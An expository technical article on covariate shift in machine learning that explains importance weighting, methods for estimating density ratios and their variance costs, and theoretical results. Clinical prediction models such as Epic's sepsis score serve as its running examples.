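# Agnostic Distribution Shift and Covariate Shift: Why Reweighting Towards the Test Data Fails When the Test Data Are Unseen

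## What changes between training and test, and what the learner knows about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later apply it to. In supervised learning, a developer fits a model to examples with known outcomes and then applies it to cases with unknown outcomes. Most of the standard theory assumes that both come from the same distribution. Often they do not, and a model that did well in development can do much worse afterwards. The classic remedy gives more weight, during training, to the examples that most resemble the future cases, but it requires a sample of those cases, which the developer often does not have.

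For example, in 2018 the American company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this model and its successor on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They mainly measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first version's AUROC was 0.84 at one system and 0.65 at another. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts an earlier test at a large academic centre, where this version's AUROC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis there and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

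The patients differed greatly between health systems. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University, and the share of Black patients ranged from 5% in Oregon to 66% at Emory in Atlanta. Epic's second version, from 2022, lets each hospital retune the model on its own past patients. All four systems did so, and the model scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Retuning may not account for the whole gain, since Epic also changed the type of model, and Wong and colleagues suspect the first version had other faults, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor.

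*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* compares the performance of intensive-care models at their original hospitals and at new ones across 82 studies. On average, the AUROC was only 0.037 lower at new hospitals, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. A developer who knows nothing about the next hospital cannot tell where in that range the model's change will fall.

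### Training distribution, test distribution and loss

Here x denotes a model's inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and y denotes the outcome. The labelled examples come from the training distribution, p_train(x, y). The model will be used and judged on the test distribution, p_test(x, y). Some papers call these the source and target distributions. Training data that the developer holds back for checking is not test data in this sense, because it still comes from p_train.

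A loss function puts a number on each error: ℓ(h(x), y) is the penalty when the model h predicts h(x) and the outcome turns out to be y, for instance the squared difference between them. The developer wants a model with a small expected loss under p_test, but cannot calculate that quantity. What the developer can calculate is the average loss on the n labelled examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

Unweighted training, known as empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model that minimises this average. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain that this is the natural choice when nothing shifts because, for any fixed model, the average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in use. If the two distributions differ, the average is instead an unbiased estimate of the expected loss at the old hospital.

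### What can change

Any joint distribution can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes how common each input is and p(y | x) is the distribution of the outcome given the input. Either factor can change between training and test.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X differs between training and test, while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. Kimura and Hino credit this formulation to Shimodaira in 2000. Clinical researchers call it case-mix shift, as in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025). For example, a model might be trained on younger patients and then used on older ones, while the risk for a patient of a given age and condition stays the same.

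The classic remedy for this case is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by its density ratio, or by an estimate of it. The density ratio, w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x), is how many times as common an input is in test as in training, so an input three times as common at the new hospital has a ratio of 3. Under covariate shift, the expected value of the weighted average loss equals the test loss.

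The distribution of Y given X can also change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of revised treatment protocols, which change the same patient's prognosis. It treats label shift as a separate case, in which disease rates differ between hospitals but the disease has the same symptoms. The distribution of X given Y then stays fixed, and by Bayes' rule the distribution of Y given X normally changes.

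Papers define "semantic shift" differently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use it for any change in Y given X, including the arrival of new classes, such as foxes in the test data of a classifier trained on dogs and cats. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) uses it only for the arrival of new classes.

Importance weighting cannot correct a change in Y given X, even when the distribution of inputs has changed too. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there and try importance weighting, but it helps little. They then discover that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings, and a given reading no longer indicates the same risk. The right fix is to calibrate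 the measurements.

That story is invented, but *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* reports a similar real result. Models trained at one site generally did worse at another. The predictors' distributions differed between sites, but adjusting for covariate shift brought little benefit. The result alone doesn't show whether the distribution of Y given X had changed or the weights were poor. Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several parts of the joint distribution usually change at once.

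### Overlap and misspecification

Two further conditions decide what covariate shift does to a model.

The first condition is overlap, which means that every input that can occur in test can also occur in training. Without overlap, the density ratio has a zero in the denominator for some test inputs and, more importantly, the training data contain no examples of those inputs to reweight. If a hospital trains a model only on adults and then uses it on children, reweighting the adults cannot add children to the training data.

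The second is whether the model class contains the true relation between X and Y. If it does not, the model is misspecified. Suppose the outcome is the square of a single input, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the developer fits a straight line by least squares. If nearly all training cases have inputs 0 and 1, the best line is close to y = x, which predicts 2 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. If nearly all test cases have inputs 1 and 2, the best line is close to y = 3x − 2. The two lines differ even though the relation between input and outcome is the same in training and test, and all three inputs occur in both. Importance weighting would move the fit from the first line towards the second. If the developer had fitted a quadratic instead, both sets of cases would have given the same curve, and no weighting would have been needed.

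According to Elayan and colleagues, the developer of a clinical model recovers the correct model whatever the mix of patients, given overlap and unlimited data. This also requires that the model class contain the correct model. With a finite sample, they note, the mix matters because the fit tends to be most accurate where the training data are densest, and the developer wants that accuracy where the future patients are.

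### What the learner knows

How the test distribution differs from the training distribution and how much the learner knows about it during training are separate questions, but researchers often conflate them. Tamang and colleagues, for example, compare three families of methods for covariate shift by their assumptions about the test inputs. The inputs are "different but related" for the first family, shifted with some overlap for the second, and "entirely unknown" for the third. The first two assumptions describe the shift, while the third describes the learner's ignorance and is compatible with a large shift, a small one or none.

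*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies learning problems by what data the learner has from each environment. An environment is one setting, such as a hospital, a state or a year, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from one or more training environments and unlabelled inputs from the test environment. In domain generalisation, it has labelled examples from the training environments but no data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that domain generalisation requires assuming that something stays the same between training and test, and methods differ in what they assume that is. The lack of test data also affects the choice of a model's settings, because the developer has no validation set that properly matches the test environment.

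The table extends their scheme with a hospital version of each situation. Three of its entries need explaining. Decorrelation weights come from the training data alone and make the input features uncorrelated or independent. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise its worst loss over a set of test distributions that the developer specifies in advance. Test-time adaptation, the subject of *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, changes a model after deployment.

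| What the learner has from or about the test distribution | Families of methods that can use it | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with one training environment | Unweighted training; decorrelation weights | A vendor has one hospital's records and does not know the buyers |
| Nothing, with several training environments | Domain generalisation | The vendor has records from ten hospitals, none of them a buyer |
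| No data, but a declared set of possible shifts | Distributionally robust optimisation | The vendor assumes limits on how far a buyer's patients can differ |
| Unlabelled test inputs, at training time | Importance weighting; other unsupervised domain adaptation | The buyer sends patient records without outcomes |
| Unlabelled test inputs, after deployment | Test-time adaptation | Records come in as the buyer admits patients |
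| A few labelled test examples | Transfer learning; fine-tuning | The buyer has past cases with known outcomes |

A method can always ignore information, so a family of methods remains available in the rows below its own if its other requirements hold, but not in the rows above, which lack information it needs. The second Epic model is in the bottom row. In the two rows above it, the learner has unlabelled inputs, which are enough to reveal a change in the distribution of X, but a change in Y given X can leave that distribution unchanged.

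### The phrase "agnostic distribution shift"

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use "agnostic distribution shift" in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* to mean a shift to test data about which the learner has no prior knowledge. The same five researchers had written of "agnostic test data" in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (2018). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, including Kuang, applied the 2020 phrase to network data in *Stable Prediction on Graphs with Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2021).

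In the 2020 paper, the learner gets one training environment and has to predict in many unknown ones. Kuang and colleagues judge a method by its average error across the test environments and the standard deviation of its error between them, both of which should be small.

They then consider domain adaptation and transfer learning, which adjust the training distribution to mimic the test distribution. They grant that these methods work well in practice, but say that they need the test data as prior knowledge and hence "cannot be applied to address the agnostic distribution shift problem". Kuang and colleagues had put this more mildly in 2018, writing that most density-ratio methods need prior knowledge of the test distribution.

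Read quickly, the passage suggests that agnostic shift is a further kind of change, beyond the covariate shift that the older methods treat. The formal set-up does not bear this out. It begins broadly, with environments whose joint distributions of X and Y may differ in any way, but the first assumption narrows this a good deal. The features X divide into stable ones, S, and unstable ones, V, and in every environment e

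E(Y^e | S^e = s, V^e = v) = E(Y^e | S^e = s) = f(s),

with the same function f throughout. The learner does not know which features are which. In a picture of a cat, to adapt an example from the 2018 paper, the ears and whiskers belong to S and the background to V. Backgrounds may go with cats in one collection of pictures and not in another, but once the ears and whiskers are given, the background adds nothing.

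So the expected outcome given all the features is the same everywhere, while the joint distribution of the features varies. This is covariate shift with an unknown test distribution. (Strictly, the assumption fixes only the mean of Y given X and lets the spread of Y vary, but under squared loss the best predictor is that mean.) The assumption is strong, and it is supported by a second one, that all the stable features are observed. If an unrecorded patient trait affects the outcome and differs between hospitals, the expected outcome given the recorded features can differ too.

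The misspecification in the title is the same kind as in the straight-line example. The true f contains curved or interaction terms, such as the product of two stable features, and the analyst fits a linear model without them. An unstable feature that happens to be correlated with a missing term then gets a coefficient it should not have. This coefficient improves predictions in the training environment, but it makes them worse in another environment if the correlation is gone there.

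Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, give the same problem a more exact name, covariate-shift generalisation. The learner has samples from the training distribution only, and must do well on an unknown test distribution with the same Y given X and the same support (the set of possible inputs). Both papers, which share Cui as an author, say that importance weighting does not carry over, but this one makes the more qualified claim that it cannot adapt to the problem "directly", because the test distribution is unknown.

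In learning theory, "agnostic" has an older and different meaning. An agnostic learner does not assume that any model in its class fits the labels, and need only come close to the best one. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) takes this definition from work of 1992. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses "agnostic" in this sense for a setting where the learner has unlabelled test inputs, which the learner of Kuang and colleagues lacks.

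Kuang and colleagues' claim that the weights can't be computed without test data is hard to dispute, since p_test is the numerator of the density ratio. It is less clear how often a developer has no substitute for the test data. Elayan and colleagues, for instance, treat the most recent training data as a sample of future patients and weight the older records towards it, which works only as far as the next patients resemble the latest ones. The claim also leaves open how much a developer loses without the weights, which depends on the model and the sample. With a correct model class, overlap and plenty of data, unweighted training would have found the right answer anyway.

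## How importance weights are computed from test inputs, and what is missing without them

Importance weights come from an identity that rewrites the expected loss on the test distribution as a weighted expected loss on the training distribution. For a fixed model h, the expected test loss is

E_test[ℓ(h(x), y)] = ∫∫ ℓ(h(x), y) p_test(x) p_test(y | x) dy dx.

Covariate shift allows p_train(y | x) to replace p_test(y | x). The next step multiplies and divides by p_train(x). This step needs overlap, because p_train(x) must be above zero wherever p_test(x) is. The result is

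∫∫ ℓ(h(x), y) [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] p_train(x) p_train(y | x) dy dx = E_train[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)].

A developer can estimate the right-hand side from the labelled training examples as (1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), and importance weighting chooses the model that minimises this average. Computing it requires p_test(x), the numerator of w, but no test outcomes, which is convenient because test inputs are usually much easier to get than test outcomes. Setting ℓ = 1 in the identity shows that the weights average 1 over the training distribution, which several of the estimators below rely on.

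### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose that y = x² exactly, the model is a straight line, and the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2], with enough of them that sampling error does not matter. Least squares with equal weights gives the line 2x − 2/3, whose mean squared error is 4/45, or about 0.089, on each of [0, 1] and [1, 2].

Suppose a buyer will use the model only on inputs spread evenly over [0, 1]. On that interval the test density is 1 and the training density is 1/2, so the density ratio is 2. Above 1, the test density and the ratio are both zero. Weighted least squares then gives the line x − 1/6. For another buyer, whose inputs are spread evenly over [1, 2], the weights are 0 below 1 and 2 above it.

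| Weights on [0, 1] and on [1, 2] | Fitted line | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (unweighted) | 2x − 2/3 | 4/45 (0.089) | 4/45 (0.089) |
| 2 and 0 | x − 1/6 | 1/180 (0.0056) | 241/180 (1.34) |
| 0 and 2 | 3x − 13/6 | 241/180 (1.34) | 1/180 (0.0056) |

The weights make the error 16 times smaller for the buyer they were meant for and 15 times larger for the other buyer. The training inputs and outcomes are the same in all three rows, so no analysis of them can show which row is the right one.

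### Estimating the ratio from two samples of inputs

The developer knows neither density, but has n training inputs x_1, …, x_n and m test inputs x′_1, …, x′_m. One could estimate each density and divide, but *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) warns that a small error in the estimated training density can produce a very large weight where that density is low, and that estimating two whole densities may be more work than the task requires. *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides by Feng and Tian (2024), points out that the ratio of two densities can be smooth and easier to estimate even when both densities are rough.

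Adil and Błasiok (2025) weakened this objection in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*. They proved that separate density estimates are good enough for estimating the average of an unknown bounded function over the test distribution, provided that both densities are learnable and very large ratios are rare. Most practitioners still estimate the ratio directly, and there are four well-known ways to do so.

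The parabola example makes them easy to compare. Suppose the weight is a constant a on [0, 1] and a constant b on [1, 2], and all the test inputs fall in [0, 1]. The correct weights are then a = 2 and b = 0.

Kernel mean matching, the method of Huang and colleagues, chooses weights that give the training inputs the same average features as the test inputs. If the features simply record which half an input falls in, their weighted training averages are a/2 and b/2. The test averages are 1 and 0, so a = 2 and b = 0. With richer inputs, matching a finite list of averages does not determine the ratio. The method therefore uses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of how similar two inputs are, which in effect compares infinitely many features at once. The weights minimise

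½ Σ_i Σ_l w_i w_l k(x_i, x_l) − Σ_i κ_i w_i, where κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j),

with each weight between 0 and a cap B and their average close to 1. Given overlap, a sufficiently flexible kernel, a high enough cap and unlimited data, the solution is exactly the density ratio.

The test inputs enter only through κ_i, which is large when training example i resembles many of them. Without a test sample, there is no test mean to match, and κ_i drops out. The first term can still be minimised, and Huang and colleagues note that their problem closely resembles a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single data set. But the resulting weights depend only on the training inputs, so they are the same for every buyer. On the parabola, they are a = b = 1.

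The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, treats the problem as one of maximum likelihood. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, introduced it in 2007. Multiplying the training density by a candidate weight function ŵ gives a guess at the test density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the true test density is from that guess:

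E_test[log(p_test(x) / (ŵ(x) p_train(x)))] = constant − E_test[log ŵ(x)].

The constant does not depend on ŵ, so the best candidate maximises the average of log ŵ(x′_j) over the test inputs. The weights must also average 1 over the training inputs, since otherwise doubling them all would improve the score. In the parabola example, we maximise log a subject to (a + b)/2 = 1, and again get a = 2 and b = 0.

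As Feng and Tian note, KLIEP uses the training inputs only in the constraint that the weights average 1. Without test inputs there is no likelihood to maximise, so all sets of weights that meet this constraint are equally good. In a common version, ŵ is a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on the test inputs, so without them there are not even candidate weights to choose from.

Least-squares importance fitting, which Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama published in 2009, minimises the average squared gap between ŵ and w over the training distribution. Expanding the square leaves a product, E_train[ŵ(x) w(x)], that contains the unknown ratio. By the identity this product equals E_test[ŵ(x)], which the test sample can estimate. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, the quantity to minimise is

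(1/2n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i)² − (1/m) Σ_j ŵ(x′_j).

On the parabola this is (a² + b²)/4 − a, which is smallest at a = 2 and b = 0. Without the second term, the minimum is at a = b = 0, which discards the entire training set. Requiring the weights to average 1 would instead make them all equal. The method is attractive because it is fast. According to *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021), KLIEP's optimisation can be time-consuming, while the unconstrained version of least-squares fitting has a closed-form solution.

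The last approach trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The developer pools the two samples, labels each input by its origin and fits any model that outputs probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n/m) · P(test | x) / P(train | x).

In the parabola example with equally large samples, all the test inputs and half the training inputs lie in [0, 1]. An input there comes from the test sample with probability 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the weight is 2. In [1, 2] the odds are zero. Practitioners often estimate these odds with logistic regression. Adil and Błasiok gave what they describe as the first guarantee for this use, for training and test distributions from the same exponential family, such as two Gaussians. Where training inputs are rare, small errors in the classifier's probabilities can change the weights a lot. If P(train | x) is 2% and the classifier estimates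 1%, the weight rises from 49 to 99. Without test inputs, the pooled sample has only one class, so a classifier has nothing to separate.

### Training without a test sample

The identity requires the test density, not a sample from it. According to Huang and colleagues, the method Shimodaira published in 2000 assumes the test density is known. An insurer that knows the age distribution of its future members could compute weights for age without seeing any of their records. A developer with neither the density nor a sample has to train another way.

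One option is to train without weighting, which gives every training example equal weight. Feng and Tian classify labelled training data without test data as insufficient in general, except for correctly specified models. For the parabola, equal weights are a reasonable hedge because the unweighted line, though never very good, has an error of 0.089 for either buyer and for any mixture of the two.

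The other option is to use a proxy for the test inputs, such as the recent records that Elayan and colleagues use, or another site's inputs. The estimators then work normally, but the weights they return target the proxy's distribution. On the parabola, suppose the proxy lies in [0, 1] but a share s of the buyer's actual inputs falls in [1, 2]. The proxy-weighted line x − 1/6 then has an error of (1 + 240s)/180, compared with 16/180 for the unweighted line. Weighting by the proxy is worse than not weighting once s exceeds 1/16, and when s is 1/2 the error is more than seven times as large.

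The parabola is a harsh case because the line fits so badly outside the interval it was weighted for. Feng and Tian give a more general bound on the error that wrong weights cause. If the loss is never more than C and there is plenty of data, the weighted model's test loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most 2C times the average gap between the weights used and the true weights. For the buyer in [1, 2], equal weights are off by 1 everywhere, and weights aimed at [0, 1] are off by 2 everywhere.

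The proxy-weighted line has a weighted loss of 0.0056 on both the training data and held-out training data weighted in the same way. This loss looks excellent, so nothing in training reveals a problem.

Validation without weights can also select the wrong model. On held-out data from the training distribution, the line x − 1/6 has an average error of 0.67 and the unweighted line 0.089. A developer who compares the two will choose the unweighted line, even for the buyer in [0, 1], for whom x − 1/6 is 16 times better. Kimura and Hino describe the usual remedy, importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out loss by its density ratio and therefore also needs test inputs.

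Weighting is still needed with a more flexible model, such as a quadratic here, despite the common objection that such a model would make it unnecessary. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, the 2008 journal version of the KLIEP paper, points out that a model can also be too flexible and vary wildly from sample to sample. The developer has to find the right degree of flexibility, usually by cross-validation, and the ordinary cross-validation score is biased under covariate shift. The developer therefore needs weights to choose between models, even if fitting them no longer requires weights.

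### What the weights cost in variance

Even the correct weights have a price. In the parabola example they discard half of the training data. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² ≈ n / E_train[w(x)²].

The approximation relies on the weights averaging 1. With 1,000 training examples, about 500 get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, so the second moment, E_train[w(x)²], is 2 and n_eff is 1000² / (500 × 4) = 500.

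The second moment can grow very fast as the distributions move apart. If the training and test inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means that differ by δ, it equals exp(δ²). A thousand examples are then worth about 370 when δ is 1 and about 18 when δ is 2. When δ is 3, the approximation gives less than one, meaning a few examples carry nearly all the weight. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, warn that a weighted model can depend on very few training examples, or even one. They add that guarantees for finite samples require the second moment to be finite, and in practice it often is not.

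A ratio with no upper limit can still have a finite second moment. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of training inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and a test density of −log x. The ratio is also −log x, which goes to infinity as x approaches zero. Its second moment is 2, the same as in the parabola example, so the effective sample size is again half the sample. But if the test density is 1/(2√x), the second moment is infinite.

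Shifts that are irrelevant to the outcome reduce the effective sample size just as much as relevant ones. Suppose each case in the parabola example also records which of two clerks entered it. Each clerk entered half of the training cases, but only the first works for the buyer. The correct weights are now 4 on a quarter of the training data and 0 elsewhere. The fitted line is the same as before, but the effective sample size has fallen from a half to a quarter of the training set.

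One way to reduce the variance is to make the weights less extreme. Kimura and Hino describe two versions. The first raises each ratio to a power between 0 and 1, so that with a power of one half a weight of 100 becomes 10. The second, the relative density ratio, replaces the denominator by a mixture of the two densities:

p_test(x) / ((1 − α) p_train(x) + α p_test(x)).

This cannot exceed 1/α. Both versions gain stability but add some bias, because the weighted average no longer estimates the test loss exactly. The cap B in kernel mean matching has a similar effect if it is set below the largest true ratio.

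### Inputs that never occur in training

A lack of overlap can go unnoticed. Suppose the parabola's training inputs still cover [0, 2], but the buyer's inputs are spread evenly over [1, 3]. The true ratio is 1 on [1, 2] and 0 below that, so its average over the training data is one half, the share of the buyer's inputs that training covers. This average could serve as a warning, but kernel mean matching and KLIEP both force their weights to average about 1, which removes the warning. With weights of 0 and 2, the fitted line is 3x − 13/6 and the weighted training loss is 0.0056. On [2, 3], the line's error is 1.34 if the parabola continues there.

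Test inputs help by showing that the buyer has cases above 2, but they don't include the outcomes for those cases. Adil and Błasiok point out that when two distributions have no inputs in common, even someone who knew both densities exactly would learn nothing about the outcomes in the test region.

### Newer methods that still take test inputs

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 propose different ways to reduce the variance or damage caused by badly estimated weights. All four use labelled training data and a sample of unlabelled test inputs.

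To handle density ratios that have no upper limit, Liu and colleagues first estimate the relative density ratio, which is bounded and usually smoother. With α = 1/2, ordinary ratios of 9 and 99 become relative ratios of 1.8 and 1.98. They then truncate the estimate just below its maximum of 1/α and convert it back into an ordinary ratio. Truncation is needed because conversion magnifies errors near the maximum. For example, estimating a relative ratio of 1.98 as 1.96 changes the ordinary ratio from 99 to 49. Their guarantees assume that some moment of the ratio higher than the second is finite, and that the numbers of unlabelled training and test samples grow as a power of the number of labelled examples. Faster growth makes the method near-optimal for a wider range of problems, so handling extreme weights this way can require more test inputs.

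Doubly robust estimation adds a second source of information. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse a version that begins with two preliminary estimates: a density ratio ŵ and a pilot model f₀ that predicts the outcome. The final model f minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (f₀(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/m) Σ_j (f₀(x′_j) − f(x′_j))².

The last term fits f to the pilot's predictions on the test inputs, as if they were real outcomes. The first term uses the weighted training data to correct for the pilot's mistakes. If either the pilot or the weights are perfect, errors in the other do no systematic harm. Lee and Ma's bound therefore contains the product of the two errors, so halving both reduces the product by three quarters. But the bound assumes that the final model class contains the true relation, so it does not apply to the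 straight line or the parabola. The method uses the test inputs twice, once to estimate ŵ and once in the last term.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems like the irrelevant clerk. Its method first uses labelled training data to learn a short summary of the inputs, which should keep whatever helps to predict the outcome. It then trains a classifier to distinguish training cases from test cases using only the summary, and converts the classifier's output into weights. Finally, it fits the model with those weights. A good summary would omit the clerk, and the weights in the example would go back from 4 to 2. The ratio also becomes easier to estimate, because the summary has fewer dimensions than the inputs.

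The risk is that the first stage's summary loses something predictive. The distribution of Y given the summary can then differ between training and test even though the distribution of Y given X does not, in which case covariate shift no longer holds for the summary. Jiao and colleagues include this error in their general bound, but they assume it is absent when deriving explicit convergence rates. Their first stage could run without test data, but the second needs them because it uses the same kind of classifier as before.

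The method that goes furthest from explicit weights is target-induced loss tilting, or TILT, from Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*. It never estimates a density ratio. It fits the sum of two functions, f + b, to the labelled training data, and penalises b for being large on the test inputs:

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) + b(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/m) Σ_j b(x′_j)².

After training, the developer discards b and uses f. In the parabola example, f would be the straight line and b something more flexible. For the buyer in [0, 1], b can absorb the line's misfit on [1, 2] without penalty, because there are no test inputs there. On [0, 1] b is penalized, so the line itself has to fit the parabola as closely as it can. With unlimited data and a flexible enough b, f comes out as x − 1/6, the same line that the correct weights give.

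Yamamoto and Wainwright proved that, under squared loss, TILT is equivalent in the limit to weighting by p_test(x) / (p_train(x) + λ p_test(x)), a form of the relative ratio that avoids extreme weights because it cannot exceed 1/λ. In one of their experiments, which had only 1,024 labelled training examples, the largest shift moved the mean of the inputs by 3 standard deviations, so the true weights had a second moment of about 8,100. Weighting by the exact ratio performed rapidly worse as the shift grew, while TILT degraded less. The bound on the weights holds even when the training and test distributions don't overlap, but it helps little in that case because test inputs that never occur in training drop out of the criterion.

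Without test inputs, TILT's penalty disappears. The flexible b can then compensate for any f, and the training data no longer determine which line to keep. The experiment used 1,024 unlabelled test inputs for the penalty. It also used 128 labelled test examples to choose λ and the other settings, which is more than the classic weighting methods require.

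## What theorems prove about the value of test inputs

All the methods above use test inputs, but how much these inputs help depends on the problem. For some problems, even complete knowledge of p_test(x) hardly helps. For others, it makes the difference between a perfect model and a useless one, and for others still, it is too little to guarantee anything. The outcome depends mainly on whether the model class is correct and how well the training data cover the test inputs.

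### Correct parametric models

Test inputs are least useful when the model is correctly specified and parametric, meaning that it has a fixed number of parameters, d. A standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. This is unweighted training with −log p(y | x) as the loss, and it is the same as least squares for regression with normally distributed noise. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, with unlimited data and a correct model, plain maximum likelihood is at least as good as any weighted version of it. He left open whether a different kind of method could do better, and what happens in finite samples.

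Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions up to a constant factor. They measure a model by its excess test loss, which is its expected test loss minus that of the best model in the class. For maximum likelihood on n training examples, with n large enough, they proved that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

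excess test loss ≤ c · Tr(I_test I_train⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a constant and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. I_train and I_test are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs. Each describes how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values.

With a single input and a single parameter, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Suppose y = βx plus noise of variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The Fisher information is then the average of x². If the training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, I_train is 1. If the test inputs have mean α and standard deviation σ, I_test is α² + σ². The least-squares estimate misses β by a random amount with variance of about 1/(n I_train), and a miss of Δ raises the expected test loss by ½ I_test Δ². The average excess test loss is therefore about

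I_test / (2n I_train) = (α² + σ²) / (2n).

Without a shift, the excess loss is 1/(2n). If the test mean moves to 3, the excess loss is ten times as large, and the developer needs ten times as many training examples for the same accuracy. A shift can also make the problem easier. If the test inputs keep a mean of 0 but have a standard deviation of ½, the excess loss falls to a quarter of its unshifted value, because an error in the slope changes the predictions less when the inputs are near zero.

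Weighting by the exact density ratio also converges to the right β, but it requires far more data. When both input distributions are normal and σ is 1, α² + 1 becomes exp(α²)(1 + 4α²)/(1 + α²) in the large-sample formula for the weighted estimate.

| Shift in the mean, α | Excess test loss without weights, in units of 1/(2n) | With the exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 186 |
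| 3 | 10 | about 30,000 |

With d independent inputs, the trace is the squared length of the mean shift plus σ²d. If σ² = 1 and the mean of one input out of 100 moves by 3, the trace rises only from 100 to 109, so plain maximum likelihood does only slightly worse. But the exact weights are as extreme as if that input were the only one.

Ge and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any method, the average excess test loss is at least Tr(I_test I_train⁻¹)/(50n) for some values of the true parameters. Maximum likelihood matches this bound apart from constants and the logarithm, so it is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst case. The bound holds with both input distributions fixed, so it covers methods designed with exact knowledge of p_test(x). A developer with that knowledge can tell where errors will matter most, but noise in the training outcomes still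 limits accuracy, and maximum likelihood already uses those outcomes about as well as any method can.

The theorem does not require the training and test inputs to overlap. In an example with logistic regression, the training inputs lie on a sphere, and the test inputs lie on a copy of that sphere shifted by a distance r perpendicular to the true parameter vector. The two spheres have almost no points in common, so there is no density ratio to weight by, but the trace only grows from about d to about d + r². A correct parametric model can extrapolate because the same few parameters determine its predictions everywhere.

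The condition that n be large enough is restrictive. For linear regression, the required sample size grows in proportion to d when the shift is small, but as d³ when it is large. The proof for logistic regression requires d⁴(1 + r⁶), although Ge and colleagues say this may be more than necessary. They argue that correct specification is becoming more realistic because large modern models can represent almost any relation. But a network with more parameters than training examples has far too few examples to meet these thresholds, and its training loss does not have the single minimum that the general theorem assumes. The theorem's assumptions are more plausible for a clinical risk score with 20 well-chosen predictors.

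### Correct models without a fixed number of parameters

The results change for nonparametric models, whose flexibility can grow with the amount of data. One such model is nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outcomes of the most similar training cases. Each training case mainly improves predictions for nearby inputs, whereas in a parametric model every case helps to estimate the same parameters. If the training data are sparse where the test inputs fall, plenty of data elsewhere will not make up for it.

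This is why a 2023 theorem of Ma, Pathak and Wainwright can seem to contradict Ge and colleagues. They showed that minimising the training loss over a class of smooth functions defined by a kernel is suboptimal under covariate shift, even though the class contains the true function. Kernel ridge regression, which adds a penalty for complicated functions, is optimal without weights if the density ratio is bounded and the penalty is chosen well. If the ratio has only a finite second moment, they proved that a version weighted by truncated ratios is optimal. These guarantees are for the worst pair of training and test input distributions that satisfies the limit on the ratio, whereas the bound of Ge and colleagues applies to each pair separately.

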